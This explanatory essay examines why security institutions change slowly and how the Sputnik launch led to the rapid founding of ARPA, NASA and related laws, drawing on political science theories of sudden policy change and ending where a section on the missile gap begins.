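# Sputnik and other shocks that produced rapid institutional reorganization

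## Why security institutions change slowly, and what counts as a rapid reorganization

A country's security establishment consists of its armed forces, intelligence agencies, defense and homeland security departments, and the executive and legislative bodies that direct and fund them. It usually changes slowly, but occasionally a shock speeds it up. A shock here is a sudden event, or sudden knowledge of one, that makes decision-makers doubt existing security arrangements. The standard example is Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Within ten months the United States had founded a civilian space agency, NASA, and a defense research agency, now called DARPA. Other alarms, some about deadlier events, have led to little more than hearings and larger budgets. Political scientists have tried to explain the difference, and the question has become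 relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) since commentators began to speak of "Sputnik moments" there.

The decade before the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001 illustrates the inertia a shock has to overcome. At least six classified reports and a dozen major unclassified studies examined weaknesses in US intelligence and counterterrorism during those years. The unclassified studies made more than 500 recommendations, 340 of them about the intelligence agencies. Amy Zegart's *Spying Blind* (2007) found that the government had carried out 35 of those 340 before the attacks and had taken no action at all on 268. Officials knew of the threat and had publicly warned Congress about it.

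### Why agencies resist change

Security agencies resist change partly because of their purpose. The military scholar Stephen Rosen wrote that military organizations have trouble changing because "they are designed not to change". The Strategy Bridge's *The New Testament of Strategic Innovation* quotes him and explains that a bureaucracy exists to perform established tasks uniformly. Once people learn a routine that works, they keep following it after the need has passed. In January 2000 CIA officers learned the full name and passport number of Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the September 11 hijackers, and discovered that he held a US visa. The agency did not put him on the State Department's watch list until August 2001. Zegart attributes the delay to habit, because forty years of work against the Soviet Union had given the CIA little reason to keep foreign terrorists out of the country.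 The agency also had no formal training program for doing so.

Budgets follow established missions. Through the 1990s, intelligence officials kept funding electronic surveillance, which was suited to counting Soviet warheads. Zegart estimates that spying by human agents received about $1.6 billion a year, a little more than the cost of building and launching one satellite.

Promotion systems and short leadership tenures help keep security institutions from changing quickly. Rosen, quoted in *Promoting Counterinsurgents* (Abu Muqawama, 2007), argues that power in a military lies in the control of promotions, so officers who rose through one kind of warfare choose their successors. Promotion rules in intelligence agencies similarly favored people who stayed inside their own agency over those who worked across agencies. Leaders who might override these incentives tend to leave early, so subordinates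 who dislike a reform can often outwait the person who ordered it. *Implementing Change* (Zegart, 2011) put the average tenure of CIA directors since 2001 at two years and that of directors of national intelligence at under a year and a half, compared with about seven years for a company's chief executive.

Members of Congress also have a stake in existing agencies, because they seek committee seats that benefit voters at home, and a committee could lose influence if the agency it oversees merges into a larger organization. Power in American government is also fragmented, which gives opponents many places to stop or weaken a change. Zegart's *September 11 and the Adaptation Failure of U.S. Intelligence Agencies* lists this fragmentation as one of three causes of the failure to adapt, along with the nature of bureaucracies and the self-interest of presidents, legislators and officials.

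Secrecy makes security institutions harder to change, because people cannot fix problems they don't know about. Sociologists use the term "structural secrecy" for the ignorance that specialization produces in any large organization, where one office does not understand another's work. Classification adds deliberate secrecy. Over seven weeks in the summer of 2001, three FBI field offices each found a clue to the September 11 plot, but the agents working on each clue did not know about the other two.

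One exception is the CIA's counterterrorism center, which the agency set up by pulling officers out of different directorates. Responsible Statecraft (2021) argues that this disproved the idea that reform needs outside pressure. The example is fair but limited, because the center was a unit inside a single agency and creating it took no authority from a rival department. George Tenet later tried to enlarge the center dramatically when he was head of the CIA, but he failed, and on September 11 only five analysts were working on Osama bin Laden.

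### What a reorganization is

A reorganization is a lasting change in who holds authority, money and responsibility, such as a new agency, a merger or a new statutory mission. It can sound like a matter of boxes on a chart. A hypothetical case that Zegart takes from the political scientists Bendor and Hammond shows why the boxes matter. An intelligence director has three bureaus, each with three analysts, and every analyst answers one question: are the groups I watch stepping up their terrorist activity? A bureau chief reports concern only if at least two of the three analysts answer yes. The director warns the president only if at least two of the three chiefs report concern. These are the nine answers:

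| | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups tied to al-Qaeda | Yes | Yes | No |
| Groups tied to Iran | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unaffiliated groups | Yes | No | No |

If each bureau covers a region, only the chief for Region A gets two or more yeses, so the president gets no warning. If each bureau covers a type of group, the chiefs for al-Qaeda and for Iran both report concern, so the president gets a warning. The analysts, their answers and the rules are the same in both arrangements.

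Governments respond to shocks in other ways as well, and these are easy to confuse with reorganization:

- **Reorganization.** The Department of Homeland Security combined 22 agencies and, by Zegart's figure, 200,000 employees.
- **Emergency program.** This is a temporary organization with special money and powers, meant to end when its task is done. Operation Warp Speed, the US effort of 2020 to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, is an example.
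- **Budget rise.** Existing bodies get more money for what they already do, as US intelligence agencies did after 2001, when, according to the Hoover Institution's *American Spies Are Fighting the Last War, Again*, their budgets "skyrocketed".
- **Change of policy.** Leaders announce new aims and leave the organization as it was. The FBI declared terrorism its first priority in 1998, and in September 2001 only 6 percent of its personnel were working on it.

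One shock can produce all four, and the attacks of 2001 came close to doing so. A reorganization differs from the other three because it changes who holds authority, money and responsibility after the alarm has passed. Such a change may or may not be wise. Hammond, quoted by Zegart, suggests that reformers restructure intelligence agencies so often because structural problems seem easier to solve than other kinds, "whether correctly or not".

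### Four theories of sudden change

John Kingdon's 1984 account of policymaking is the one other scholars use most. Kingdon started from the 1972 "garbage can" model. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that in this model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision arise separately and combine unpredictably. Kingdon sorted the mixture into three streams: problems that officials might attend to, worked-out proposals, and politics, which includes elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. A policy window is the short period in which a recognized problem, an available solution and favorable politics coincide, and most windows close before anyone uses them.

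The stream of proposals moves more slowly than the others. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, describe how a proposal circulates for years among researchers, congressional staff and planning offices while its backers trim it until it looks workable, affordable and acceptable to elected officials. Attention shifts much faster, so somebody has usually prepared a timely solution earlier, perhaps for another problem. Kingdon wrote that advocates "lie in wait" with their solutions at hand. "Policy entrepreneurs" are the people who join a solution to a problem when the window opens. Kingdon also expected an event to hold attention only if it strengthened a worry already "in the back of people's minds".

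Critics reasonably call Kingdon's multiple streams framework loose. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, repeat an earlier review's complaint that scholars use Kingdon's terms without agreeing on their definitions. They also counted 334 articles that applied the framework between 2014 and 2022. About two-thirds covered health, governance or the environment, and defense was not among the six most studied fields, so the theory is mostly untested on security institutions.

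Thomas Birkland took one element of Kingdon's scheme, the focusing event, and defined it precisely enough to study. Broadly, a focusing event is one that draws public and official attention to a problem. Under Birkland's definition, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes in full, the event is sudden and relatively rare, and it does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. Birkland calls such events only "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will attract.

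The effects of this attention vary widely. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, while school shootings in the United States regularly fill the agenda but seldom change policy. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, attributes part of the variation to how organized groups respond, since some work to widen the issue and others to contain it. DeLeo and colleagues caution that a new law passed after a disaster does not prove that anyone learned anything, because many such laws only send more money to existing institutions.

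Birkland's condition that policymakers and the public learn of an event at almost the same time fits security affairs badly. Governments often learn of a danger from secret intelligence long before the public does, sometimes years before. The definition of a shock given above therefore includes sudden *knowledge* of an event.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed a single theory, which they called "punctuated equilibrium," to explain both calm and upheaval in policy. A legislature and a president can deal with only a few issues at a time, so they leave the rest to small communities of specialists in agencies, legislative subcommittees and interest groups. Where one interest dominates such a community, Baumgartner and Jones call it a policy monopoly, and a simple, favorable public image protects it. Civilian nuclear power had a policy monopoly for as long as people associated it with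 progress and expertise. Inside a monopoly, pressure for change meets counter-pressure, and policy changes in small steps.

When the public image of an issue changes, outsiders decide that it is their business, and each newcomer attracts others. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of crime in the late 1960s, when press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. A single huge event can set off this kind of rapid change, and so can small events that accumulate. The newcomers often rewrite the rules and create new institutions, which stay in place after public attention has moved on.

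The fourth body of theory is a dispute over what makes armed forces innovate. Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984, reissued 2014), studied France, Britain and Germany between the world wars, using organization theory and balance-of-power theory. Posen argues that military organizations like settled doctrine because it reduces uncertainty, which, according to a Niskanen Center article on his view, includes the possibility that civilian officials will intervene. Officers therefore have little reason to innovate on their own, and change comes when a growing outside threat leads civilian leaders to step in. Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991, reissued 1994), argues instead that armies and navies can respond to a changed strategic situation from within. Senior officers form a new idea of how to win the next war, turn it into new tasks, and open a path of promotion for the younger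 officers who are good at them. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* calls the two positions top-down and bottom-up.

The dispute is over whether civilians' control of money and orders matters more than senior officers' control of promotions, and the answer affects how fast change can happen. A minister can act in a week, but officers take decades to rise, so USNI Blog's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's "New Ways of War"* (2014) puts the pace of institutional change in a service at a generation. Both books explain how existing services learn to fight differently. This is a narrower question than how governments create new agencies, so applying their predictions here requires some extrapolation.

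| Theory | Prediction after a shock | Finding that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Kingdon | A new body appears quickly only where a worked-out proposal existed and politics favored it | Officials design and found a major body from nothing in weeks |
| Birkland | Sudden, severe, public events raise an issue on the agenda more than slow or hidden ones | Governments act as fast on secret knowledge as on public disasters |
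| Baumgartner and Jones | Long stability, then a large jump once outsiders join in, and the new body outlives the attention | Steady, moderate adjustment, or new bodies that vanish when attention does |
| Posen | Civilian leaders force change as the outside threat grows | Services reform themselves before civilians step in |
| Rosen | Lasting change takes a generation and depends on promotions, so a shock alone does little | Lasting change within a few years against the wishes of senior officers |

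### A chain of seven parts

Each theory is strong on a different stage of the process that leads from alarm to institutional change. Taken in sequence, they suggest that a rapid reorganization needs seven things.

1. **A noticed or trusted signal.** The public sees something happen, as in Birkland's theory, or leaders receive secret information that they believe.
2. **Agreement on the threat and its author.** Decision-makers share a view of what the danger is and which state, group or failure stands behind it. This is Baumgartner and Jones's policy image. It need not be accurate, and threat inflation, which means describing a danger as larger or more certain than the available evidence supports, can produce agreement too.
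3. **A prepared plan.** Somebody wrote the proposal before the shock, and officials adopt it afterwards. This comes straight from Kingdon.
4. **A sponsor.** A person with direct access to top decision-makers carries the plan through. Kingdon's entrepreneurs are looser figures, and may stand well outside government. Posen would look for the sponsor among civilians and Rosen among senior officers.
5. **Legal authority and money.** A statute, order or directive creates the body, and funds follow. That document is the founding act.
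6. **A way past the agencies that lose.** Zegart observes that the losers in a political fight help to design the agency that defeats them, and can load it with rules that hinder its work. Somebody has to buy them off, go around them or overrule them.
7. **A reason for the new body to last.** Attention fades. What remains may be a permanent mission, a committee or an industry that benefits from the body, or, on Rosen's account, a career path for the people in it.

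The order is only roughly chronological, since the plan by definition comes before the shock. The chain is also not a law. If a reorganization went ahead and lasted without one of the parts, that would show that the part is dispensable or replaceable. A shock that had most of the parts but led to no reorganization would suggest that the missing part was decisive.

### Delay to founding act

The simplest measure of speed for comparing cases is the delay to founding act, the number of days between a shock and the founding act that followed it. For Sputnik and NASA, whose founding statute President Eisenhower signed on July 29, 1958, the delay was 298 days. The count depends on the starting date, which is easy to choose for a satellite launch but hard for a danger that comes to light over several years. A short delay may also follow long preparation that the count leaves out. A shock that led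 to no founding act has no delay to measure, so averaging only the shocks that did makes governments look faster than they are.

The length of the delay before a reorganization does not show how good the reorganization is. Zegart, in *Flawed by Design*, argues that political compromise left the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council hampered from the start. Restructuring does not reliably help businesses either. Zegart's later review cites estimates that 70 percent or more of corporate mergers fail to deliver the promised benefits. *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?*, a 2006 reply to Zegart's work, objects that the need to reorganize in the face of new threats is an unjustified assumption. If the reply is right, a long delay may sometimes reflect good judgment.

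The count also doesn't show whether a new institution lasts. The US government created the Terrorist Threat Integration Center in 2003, after the September 11 attacks, and by the end of 2004 the National Counterterrorism Center had replaced it.

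## A public shock and a president's authority: Sputnik, ARPA and NASA

Sputnik surprised the American public, the press and most of Congress, but it did not much surprise President Eisenhower or the CIA, who had expected a Soviet satellite for about two years and attached little military importance to it. Pressure to reorganize therefore came from people without access to the secret intelligence. Eisenhower resisted some of that pressure and used the rest to win changes he already wanted.

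### What Washington knew

In July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a program of shared earth-science research that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. The Soviet Union soon announced the same intention. According to Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, the CIA estimated in December 1955 that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 it brought the date forward to 1957.

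Nobody in Washington knew when the Soviet Union would launch Sputnik. In July 1957 a Soviet scientist told a colleague that the launch would be in September or October, but on September 30, four days before it happened, the CIA published a report that made a launch seem some way off. In an internal review in 1958, the agency conceded that it had estimated Soviet capabilities but had never predicted a launch.

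The dated estimates support Ryan and Keeley's account, though one would expect it to be friendly to the CIA, since they wrote for the agency's own journal and the agency had been answering charges of an intelligence failure since the week of the launch. The agency's shorter summaries are a little too confident. In its notes to a collection of released documents, the CIA states that its scientists reported in June 1957 that a launch was imminent. The June 27 article that Ryan and Keeley describe was more hesitant and found "nothing new" in the latest official Soviet announcements.

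The United States could probably have launched first. Eisenhower's advisers had told him in 1955 that the first satellite would bring prestige, and his assistant Nelson Rockefeller called it a race "that we cannot afford to lose". The Army offered to use its existing Redstone missile. The administration instead chose the Navy's Vanguard, whose rocket was still partly being designed and would not be ready until 1958, a year after the date the Army proposed.

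The administration chose Vanguard because it carried better instruments, kept military technology out of view and left the ballistic missile programs undisturbed. A scientific satellite would also help establish the principle that a spacecraft may pass over another country without provoking it, which the United States would need for the spy satellites it hoped to build. The historian Yanek Mieczkowski, whom Ryan and Keeley quote, says the administration "rated science higher than speed".

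### From the first signal to the Vanguard explosion

Sputnik lifted off at 10:26 p.m. Moscow time on October 4, 1957. By the time Radio Moscow announced the launch about three hours later, the 184-pound sphere had crossed the United States twice without anyone noticing, according to NASA's *Sputnik Night*. Its radio transmitters sent out a steady beep for 23 days, and amateurs with suitable receivers could hear it as the satellite passed.

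The government could not keep the launch secret, as it could an intelligence estimate, because the public could hear the satellite's beep. The launch therefore met Birkland's condition that officials and the public learn of a focusing event at almost the same time. It harmed nobody, so its effect depended on what people inferred from it. In late August the Soviet Union had announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent, and many Americans had dismissed the claim as propaganda. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit made the claim credible.

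Eisenhower told reporters on October 9 that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". He added that the American program had never been a race and that its satellite would send back more information. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, replied that perhaps the American satellite would also have chrome trim and automatic windshield wipers. Senator Stuart Symington, another Democrat, demanded a special session of Congress and a "missile czar".

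The president was calm partly because he knew more than his critics. Photographs from U-2 spy planes indicated that the Soviets were not far ahead in long-range missiles. He also believed that Moscow's short-term strategy was to provoke one crisis after another so that the United States would damage its economy by answering each with a larger military budget. But he could not easily explain his confidence in public without revealing the U-2 flights. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, advised him in November to disclose that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites. Eisenhower refused, and talk of a "missile gap" soon spread.

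Eisenhower's staff were less calm than he appeared. The journalist Charles Murphy, writing in *Fortune* a few months later, described the week after the launch as "one prolonged nightmare". On October 8 Eisenhower ordered the Defense Department to get the Army's Redstone ready as a backup. According to NASA's *One Small Ball in the Air*, the order did not reach the Army's rocket center until November 8.

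By then the Soviets had launched Sputnik 2, which went up on November 3 carrying a dog named Laika. It weighed 1,120 pounds, six times as much as the first Sputnik, and weakened the argument that the first small satellite was just a stunt. Four days later Eisenhower spoke on television in a different tone and warned that the country "could fall behind" unless it acted. He also announced that James Killian, the head of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would become his full-time science adviser.

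Killian's post came out of a meeting on October 15 between Eisenhower and a committee of scientists who until then had advised the Office of Defense Mobilization, which planned for a wartime economy. Many of the scientists Eisenhower consulted thought, as he did, that the satellite meant little. But they warned that the Soviet Union could overtake American science within ten or twenty years, and they urged him to bring scientists into government permanently. One person who attended such a session recalled the president saying he had felt the need for this help "time and again". Eisenhower sent the committee to the Pentagon on October 15 to repeat its case. Around the beginning of December, he added five members and moved it into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee.

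The scientists could move this fast because they had worked out their program beforehand. Killian had presented most of it to a Senate subcommittee in June 1956. He argued that modern weapons cut across the boundaries between the Army, Navy and Air Force, and that the services rarely came up with radical ideas themselves. He wanted the country to train more scientists and engineers and to do more basic research, meaning work aimed at new principles rather than particular hardware. Few people acted on this program in 1956, but Eisenhower adopted nearly all of it after Sputnik.

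Johnson's Senate subcommittee opened its hearings on November 25 and heard 73 witnesses, which kept the subject in the newspapers for weeks. NASA's history of its own founding highlights two of them. John Hagen, the director of Vanguard, testified that his team could have beaten Sputnik with a higher priority, which he had requested in 1955 without ever receiving an answer. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, said nobody had sped up American rocket programs since Sputnik because there was no need. Johnson remarked that Americans could apparently have adequate defense and their cake too, with "whipped cream on it".

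On December 6, while the hearings were still under way, the first complete Vanguard rocket rose about a yard from its pad in Florida, fell back and exploded. The United States first reached orbit on January 31, 1958, with Explorer 1. The Army launched it on a rocket derived from the Redstone, the missile the administration had passed over in 1955.

### Did the public panic?

By the usual account, Sputnik shocked the American public. NASA's *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age* describes a "Pearl Harbor" effect on American opinion. The physicist Herbert York, who became ARPA's chief scientist, later recalled that everyone was shocked and that the sophisticated and the unsophisticated differed only in degree. Less than two weeks after the launch, the US Information Agency, the government's overseas publicity service, reported near-hysteria in the United States. According to NASA's summary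 of that analysis, the Information Agency thought the American reaction was making allied countries more anxious.

Surveys from the time do not fit this picture well. Donald Michael, a social psychologist and physicist, presented them to a Washington seminar in October 1958 and published a review of the subject in 1960. The seminar's minutes, International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958), preserve the figures Michael gave:

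| Survey | Finding |
|---|---|
| Gallup | About half of those asked were surprised by the launch |
| Gallup, in Washington and Chicago | 50 percent thought it a blow to American prestige |
| Gallup, on the next great scientific advance | 60 percent expected it to come from the United States, not the Soviet Union |
| Opinion Research Corporation | 13 percent thought the country dangerously behind, 36 percent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 percent thought it was at least level |
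| *Minneapolis Star and Tribune*, in Minnesota | 65 percent thought the United States could launch a satellite within 30 days |
| Sidney Hollander Associates, in Baltimore | 54 percent had no idea how the Russians had done it, and 25 percent thought they tried harder |

Many people barely knew what had happened. Six months before the launch, half of American adults had never heard of an earth satellite. In Baltimore, about 17 percent had a realistic idea of what one was, and weeks of newspaper diagrams hardly changed that. A reporter in Sheboygan, Wisconsin, found that people typically responded with a grin and a joke.

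Michael concluded that if there was any trauma, "it occurred in Washington and not among the general public". Officials had judged the public's mood by the amount of news coverage, which was a poor guide. The *New York Times* ran a three-row headline on the launch, while the *Milwaukee Sentinel* ran a short article on page three. Michael judged that most Americans' reaction was closer to the Milwaukee paper's.

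The evidence for this is decent but patchy. Several of the polls covered only one or two cities or a single state, and some answers show ignorance as much as calm. People who expected an American satellite within 30 days, for example, may not have known how rockets work. The Opinion Research Corporation's figures also add up to 49 percent who thought the country was behind to some degree. The pollster Samuel Lubell talked to people in New Jersey and found misgivings beneath their apparent unconcern. Unease was probably common, but if the country had been panicking, more than 13 percent would have said it was "dangerously" behind.

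Most of the alarm came from people with a stake in it. Democrats wanted to attack a popular Republican president on defense, the armed services wanted money for missiles, and the aerospace press wanted a bigger program. Many scientists had given warnings that nobody had heeded. Some of these people were sincere, and some were right about Soviet rockets, but their alarm did not represent public opinion. It still had an effect because officials believed the public was frightened and felt they had to respond. Leaders' belief that an event has alarmed the public may be enough to start a reorganization.

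Historians have disagreed mainly about how well Eisenhower responded. Walter McDougall's *...The Heavens and the Earth* (1985) treats Sputnik as a turning point toward technocracy, in which the state funds and directs technological change for its own purposes. In McDougall's account, Eisenhower was right to fear this change but failed to stop it. Robert Divine, in *The Sputnik Challenge* (1993), approves of the president's restraint but faults him for never calming the country. Mieczkowski, in *Eisenhower's Sputnik Moment* (2013), defends Eisenhower more strongly and doubts that there was much spontaneous panic. The polls support Mieczkowski on the extent of the panic, and they also suggest that Eisenhower misjudged Congress and the press more than he misjudged the voters.

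The institutional response came in five steps, each of which built on something older:

| Step | Date | Days after Sputnik | What it built on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential science adviser | November 7, 1957 | 34 | An existing committee of scientists |
| ARPA, by Defense Department directive | February 7, 1958 | 126 | Satellite and missile defense projects of the three services |
| NASA, by statute | July 29, 1958 | 298 | A civilian aviation research agency |
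| Defense Reorganization Act | August 6, 1958 | 306 | Eisenhower's long campaign for a unified military |
| National Defense Education Act | September 2, 1958 | 333 | Earlier proposals for federal aid to education |

### ARPA: an order over the services' objections

Neil McElroy, an executive from the soap company Procter & Gamble who was new to government, became secretary of defense five days after Sputnik. On the day of the launch he happened to be touring the Army's rocket center in Huntsville, Alabama, where the engineer Wernher von Braun and several generals pleaded with him to let the Army into space.

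All three services wanted the job. The Air Force and the Army each claimed space outright, and Army officers called the moon "the high ground". The Navy, which had no chance of getting everything, proposed a joint organization. The outcome mattered greatly because nobody had settled which service would operate the new weapons, and each hoped to keep the systems it developed. Eisenhower was also holding budgets down, so a service that lost might shrink permanently.

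McElroy did not want to choose among them. Charles Thomas, who ran the chemical company Monsanto, and the physicist Ernest Lawrence first suggested reviving the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. McElroy thought that impossible in peacetime. In the same conversation they arrived at the idea of a strong advanced research agency reporting directly to the secretary. McElroy may have liked the idea because he had kept a small research group of that kind at Procter & Gamble. In 1954 a House subcommittee had also made a similar proposal, that the secretary's own office pay for basic research that no service would start. ARPA therefore had a plan prepared in advance, though only in outline.

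On November 6 McElroy asked the department's chief lawyer whether he could create such a body without a new law and whether it could spend money Congress had appropriated for the services. The lawyer said yes to both. On November 20 McElroy told Congress he was about to set up a "Special Projects Agency" to develop the "vast weapon systems of the future", and the next day he sent the services a draft charter.

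The Army, the Navy and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the services' senior officers, responded within two days by trying to confine the agency to satellites and missile defense. They all objected to the words "manage" and "operate", because until then the secretary's office had only set policy and the services had run things. They also tried to take away the agency's power to sign contracts. McElroy gave way on some of the wording and accepted a new name, the Advanced Research Projects Agency, but he kept the power to sign contracts and to add other projects later.

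The resistance then hardened, and on December 6 the Joint Chiefs put in writing their refusal to agree. The secretary of the Air Force argued that McElroy had no legal right to let the agency run laboratories or sign contracts. While McElroy was in Europe for a NATO meeting, the Air Force set up its own directorate to run satellites and missile defense, and McElroy forced it to back down. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's missile program, told senators that ARPA would be "a very great mistake".

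Eisenhower's backing settled the matter. He had commanded the Allied armies in Europe, had once favored merging the services into one, and was furious at their competition over missiles. Admiral John Clark, who became ARPA's deputy director, later said, "The fact they didn't want an ARPA is one reason Ike did." In his State of the Union message on January 9, 1958, Eisenhower said of harmful service rivalries that "America wants them stopped" and endorsed the new agency.

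Congress caused the last delay. Carl Vinson, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, objected that McElroy was creating an operating agency without legislation and was asking a different committee for money to build its facilities. The outcome was so uncertain that Lawrence Gise, who had agreed to run ARPA's administration, was promised another job in case the agency "went up in blue smoke". Vinson finally accepted a clause that authorized the secretary to carry out advanced projects but did not name ARPA.

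McElroy issued the directive founding ARPA on February 7, 1958, 126 days after Sputnik's launch. DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* identifies it as Directive 5105.15. McElroy had essentially decided to create the agency by November 6, after 33 days. The other 93 days went on objections and legal argument, which a secretary with weaker support from the president might never have got through.

This fits Posen's theory better than Rosen's because civilians forced the change on officers who opposed it, although ARPA did not change how the services fought.

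The services failed to prevent ARPA's creation, but they helped to shape it. McElroy had promised that ARPA would normally contract through their purchasing offices and use their laboratories. Roy Johnson, the General Electric executive he chose as director, considered taking over von Braun's Army team and another rocket laboratory but decided against both, partly because advisers warned that administering them would overwhelm ARPA. Instead, ARPA issued "ARPA orders", which specified what a particular service office should buy and what progress it should report. ARPA could deal with that office without going through the service's headquarters.

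Zegart's point that losers load a new agency with rules that hinder it holds only partly here. The concession left ARPA without property or a large staff to defend it, but it also kept the agency lean. By June 1959 it had about seventy professionals.

Government salaries were too low to attract many good engineers quickly, so ARPA hired them through the Institute for Defense Analyses, a private nonprofit that could pay more and borrow people from companies for a year or two. Eight were at work by May 1958 and about 25 by midyear, and they planned most of the first program. Critics complained almost at once that people on loan from industry were helping to choose which companies got contracts. ARPA responded over the next year by giving regular officials more control. Its first full budget was $520 million, the largest in its first seventeen years, though some of that went to projects the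 military services had already begun.

### NASA: a statute around an existing agency

Eisenhower was already deciding who should take over much of ARPA's work a few days before its founding, when he asked Killian to plan a national space program and recommend a military or civilian organization to run it. The clause that satisfied Vinson also let the Defense Department pursue space projects chosen by the president, but only for one year. Lyndon Johnson called ARPA "a temporary expediency".

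Killian had written to Eisenhower on December 30 that many scientists held "deeply felt convictions" against military control of space. They feared it would narrow research to military aims and give all American space activity a military reputation. The State Department also wanted to compete with the Soviets without appearing to have military motives.

A panel of the science advisory committee compared the candidates in February 1958. NASA's account gives the reasoning of one participant, S. Paul Johnston. Creating a wholly new agency would take too long. The Atomic Energy Commission had friends in Congress but knew nothing about space. ARPA would need very little legislation but would bring secrecy and military priorities. That left the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which had carried out civilian aviation research for more than forty years, and space looked like "a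 logical evolutionary step" for it.

On March 5 Killian, Rockefeller and the budget director recommended building the civilian program on NACA, and Eisenhower agreed immediately. The budget office drafted a bill, which reached Congress in mid-April. NASA therefore had sponsors inside the White House and an existing organization to build on, though its plan was only a few months old.

ARPA's director, Roy Johnson, publicly attacked the bill, testifying that the military should not have to justify itself to a civilian agency if it wanted to put a man into space. He later called space for peace "space for fun". He and York had not seen the draft until a day before the White House sent it to Congress. His testimony contradicted the policy of the president who had backed ARPA. Killian's circle already thought a businessman was the wrong choice for the job, and they never warmed to him.

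Congress was more interested in who would supervise the new agency. The House bill created a weak advisory committee of seventeen members, which Eisenhower preferred. The Senate wanted a strong policy board of seven, which he thought would usurp his authority. On July 7 Lyndon Johnson went to the White House and suggested that the president chair the board himself. Eisenhower accepted, Congress passed the bill on July 16, and he signed it on July 29. The Soviet launch on May 15 of Sputnik 3, which weighed almost a ton and a half, had helped the bill pass.

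NASA opened on October 1, 1958, with a budget of about $340 million and 8,240 employees, of whom 8,000 came from NACA, the old aviation agency. All five of its sites also came from NACA: research centers in Virginia, Ohio and California, a rocket range and an aircraft test range. This largely explains how the government could found NASA in ten months. It was still a reorganization rather than a renaming, because the law gave a research body responsibility for a national program, and Eisenhower transferred other agencies' space projects and money to NASA on the day it opened.

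### Two more laws

Eisenhower sent Congress his plan for the Defense Department on April 3, 1958, the day after he proposed NASA. He had written nearly all of the bill himself. He said that separate warfare by land, sea and air was gone forever, and he asked Congress to give the secretary clearer authority over the services. He had wanted this for more than a decade, and Sputnik gave him the opportunity. The Defense Reorganization Act created a director of defense research and engineering, who ranked above the assistant secretaries and supervised all of the department's research, including ARPA's. York took the post.

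The National Defense Education Act had a similar history. Bills for federal aid to education had failed for years over racial segregation, church schools and fear of federal control. Two Alabama Democrats, Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott, were interested in federal scholarships before the launch. After Sputnik, they could present aid to education as a defense measure, and claims that the Soviet Union was training more scientists and engineers helped their case.

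The resulting law provided roughly $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. It changed funding more than authority, so it was closer to a budget increase than a reorganization. But it gave the federal government a role in ordinary schools and colleges, which opponents had long blocked.

Research funding grew by more and for longer. Spending on research and development by the Defense Department, NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission rose from under $5 billion a year in 1959 to more than $13 billion in 1964, about twice what the trend of the late 1950s would have produced. Baumgartner and Jones would expect new institutions to keep growing like this after the alarm that created them has faded. But the space race continued, so the shock of 1957 was not the only reason the new agencies grew.

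### How ARPA lost space and survived

ARPA's space program lasted less than two years. NASA took over scientific satellites and other civilian projects beginning in October 1958, and TIROS, a weather satellite that ARPA had started, followed in 1959, according to DARPA. York, in his new post, worked to remove ARPA from military space as well. On September 18, 1959, McElroy gave the services back much of what they had fought over in 1957. The Air Force received the reconnaissance and missile-warning satellites, the Navy the navigation satellites, and the Army the communications satellites.

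Roy Johnson left disillusioned late that year. He had wanted a military space force, crewed spacecraft that could maneuver and land, and a budget of about $1 billion a year. By the 1961 fiscal year ARPA's budget had fallen from $520 million to just over $200 million. The agency had no laboratories, no statute that named it and no obvious mission.

ARPA did have several assignments to which Johnson had paid little attention. The largest was research on defense against ballistic missiles, which took between 40 and 50 percent of the budget through the mid-1960s. ARPA also worked on detecting secret nuclear tests, which mattered to Eisenhower because he was negotiating for a test ban, and on solid rocket fuel and new materials. Each assignment had some connection to the White House or its scientists, which gave ARPA protection that its legal position did not.

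Austin Betts, an Army general who ran the agency in 1960, repaired relations with the rest of the Pentagon. He accepted small jobs from York's office, particularly ones that involved several services or belonged to none, and replaced the staff borrowed from industry with officers and civil servants. His successor, Jack Ruina, put scientific quality ahead of immediate military use. ARPA began to fund computer science under Ruina, and this work later produced the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew.

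The services criticized ARPA less once it stopped competing with them for satellites. It now did research that they tended to neglect and gave them the results when these became useful. The agency also managed without stable leadership. Until 1970 no director actively ran it for more than two and a half years. In older agencies such turnover helps subordinates wait out reforms, but ARPA had few subordinates and little routine to protect, so each director could change its direction. In 1972 the Defense Department made it a separate defense agency and restored, at least formally, the direct line to the secretary that McElroy had given it in 1958.

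## How threats get exaggerated: the Gaither Report and the missile gap

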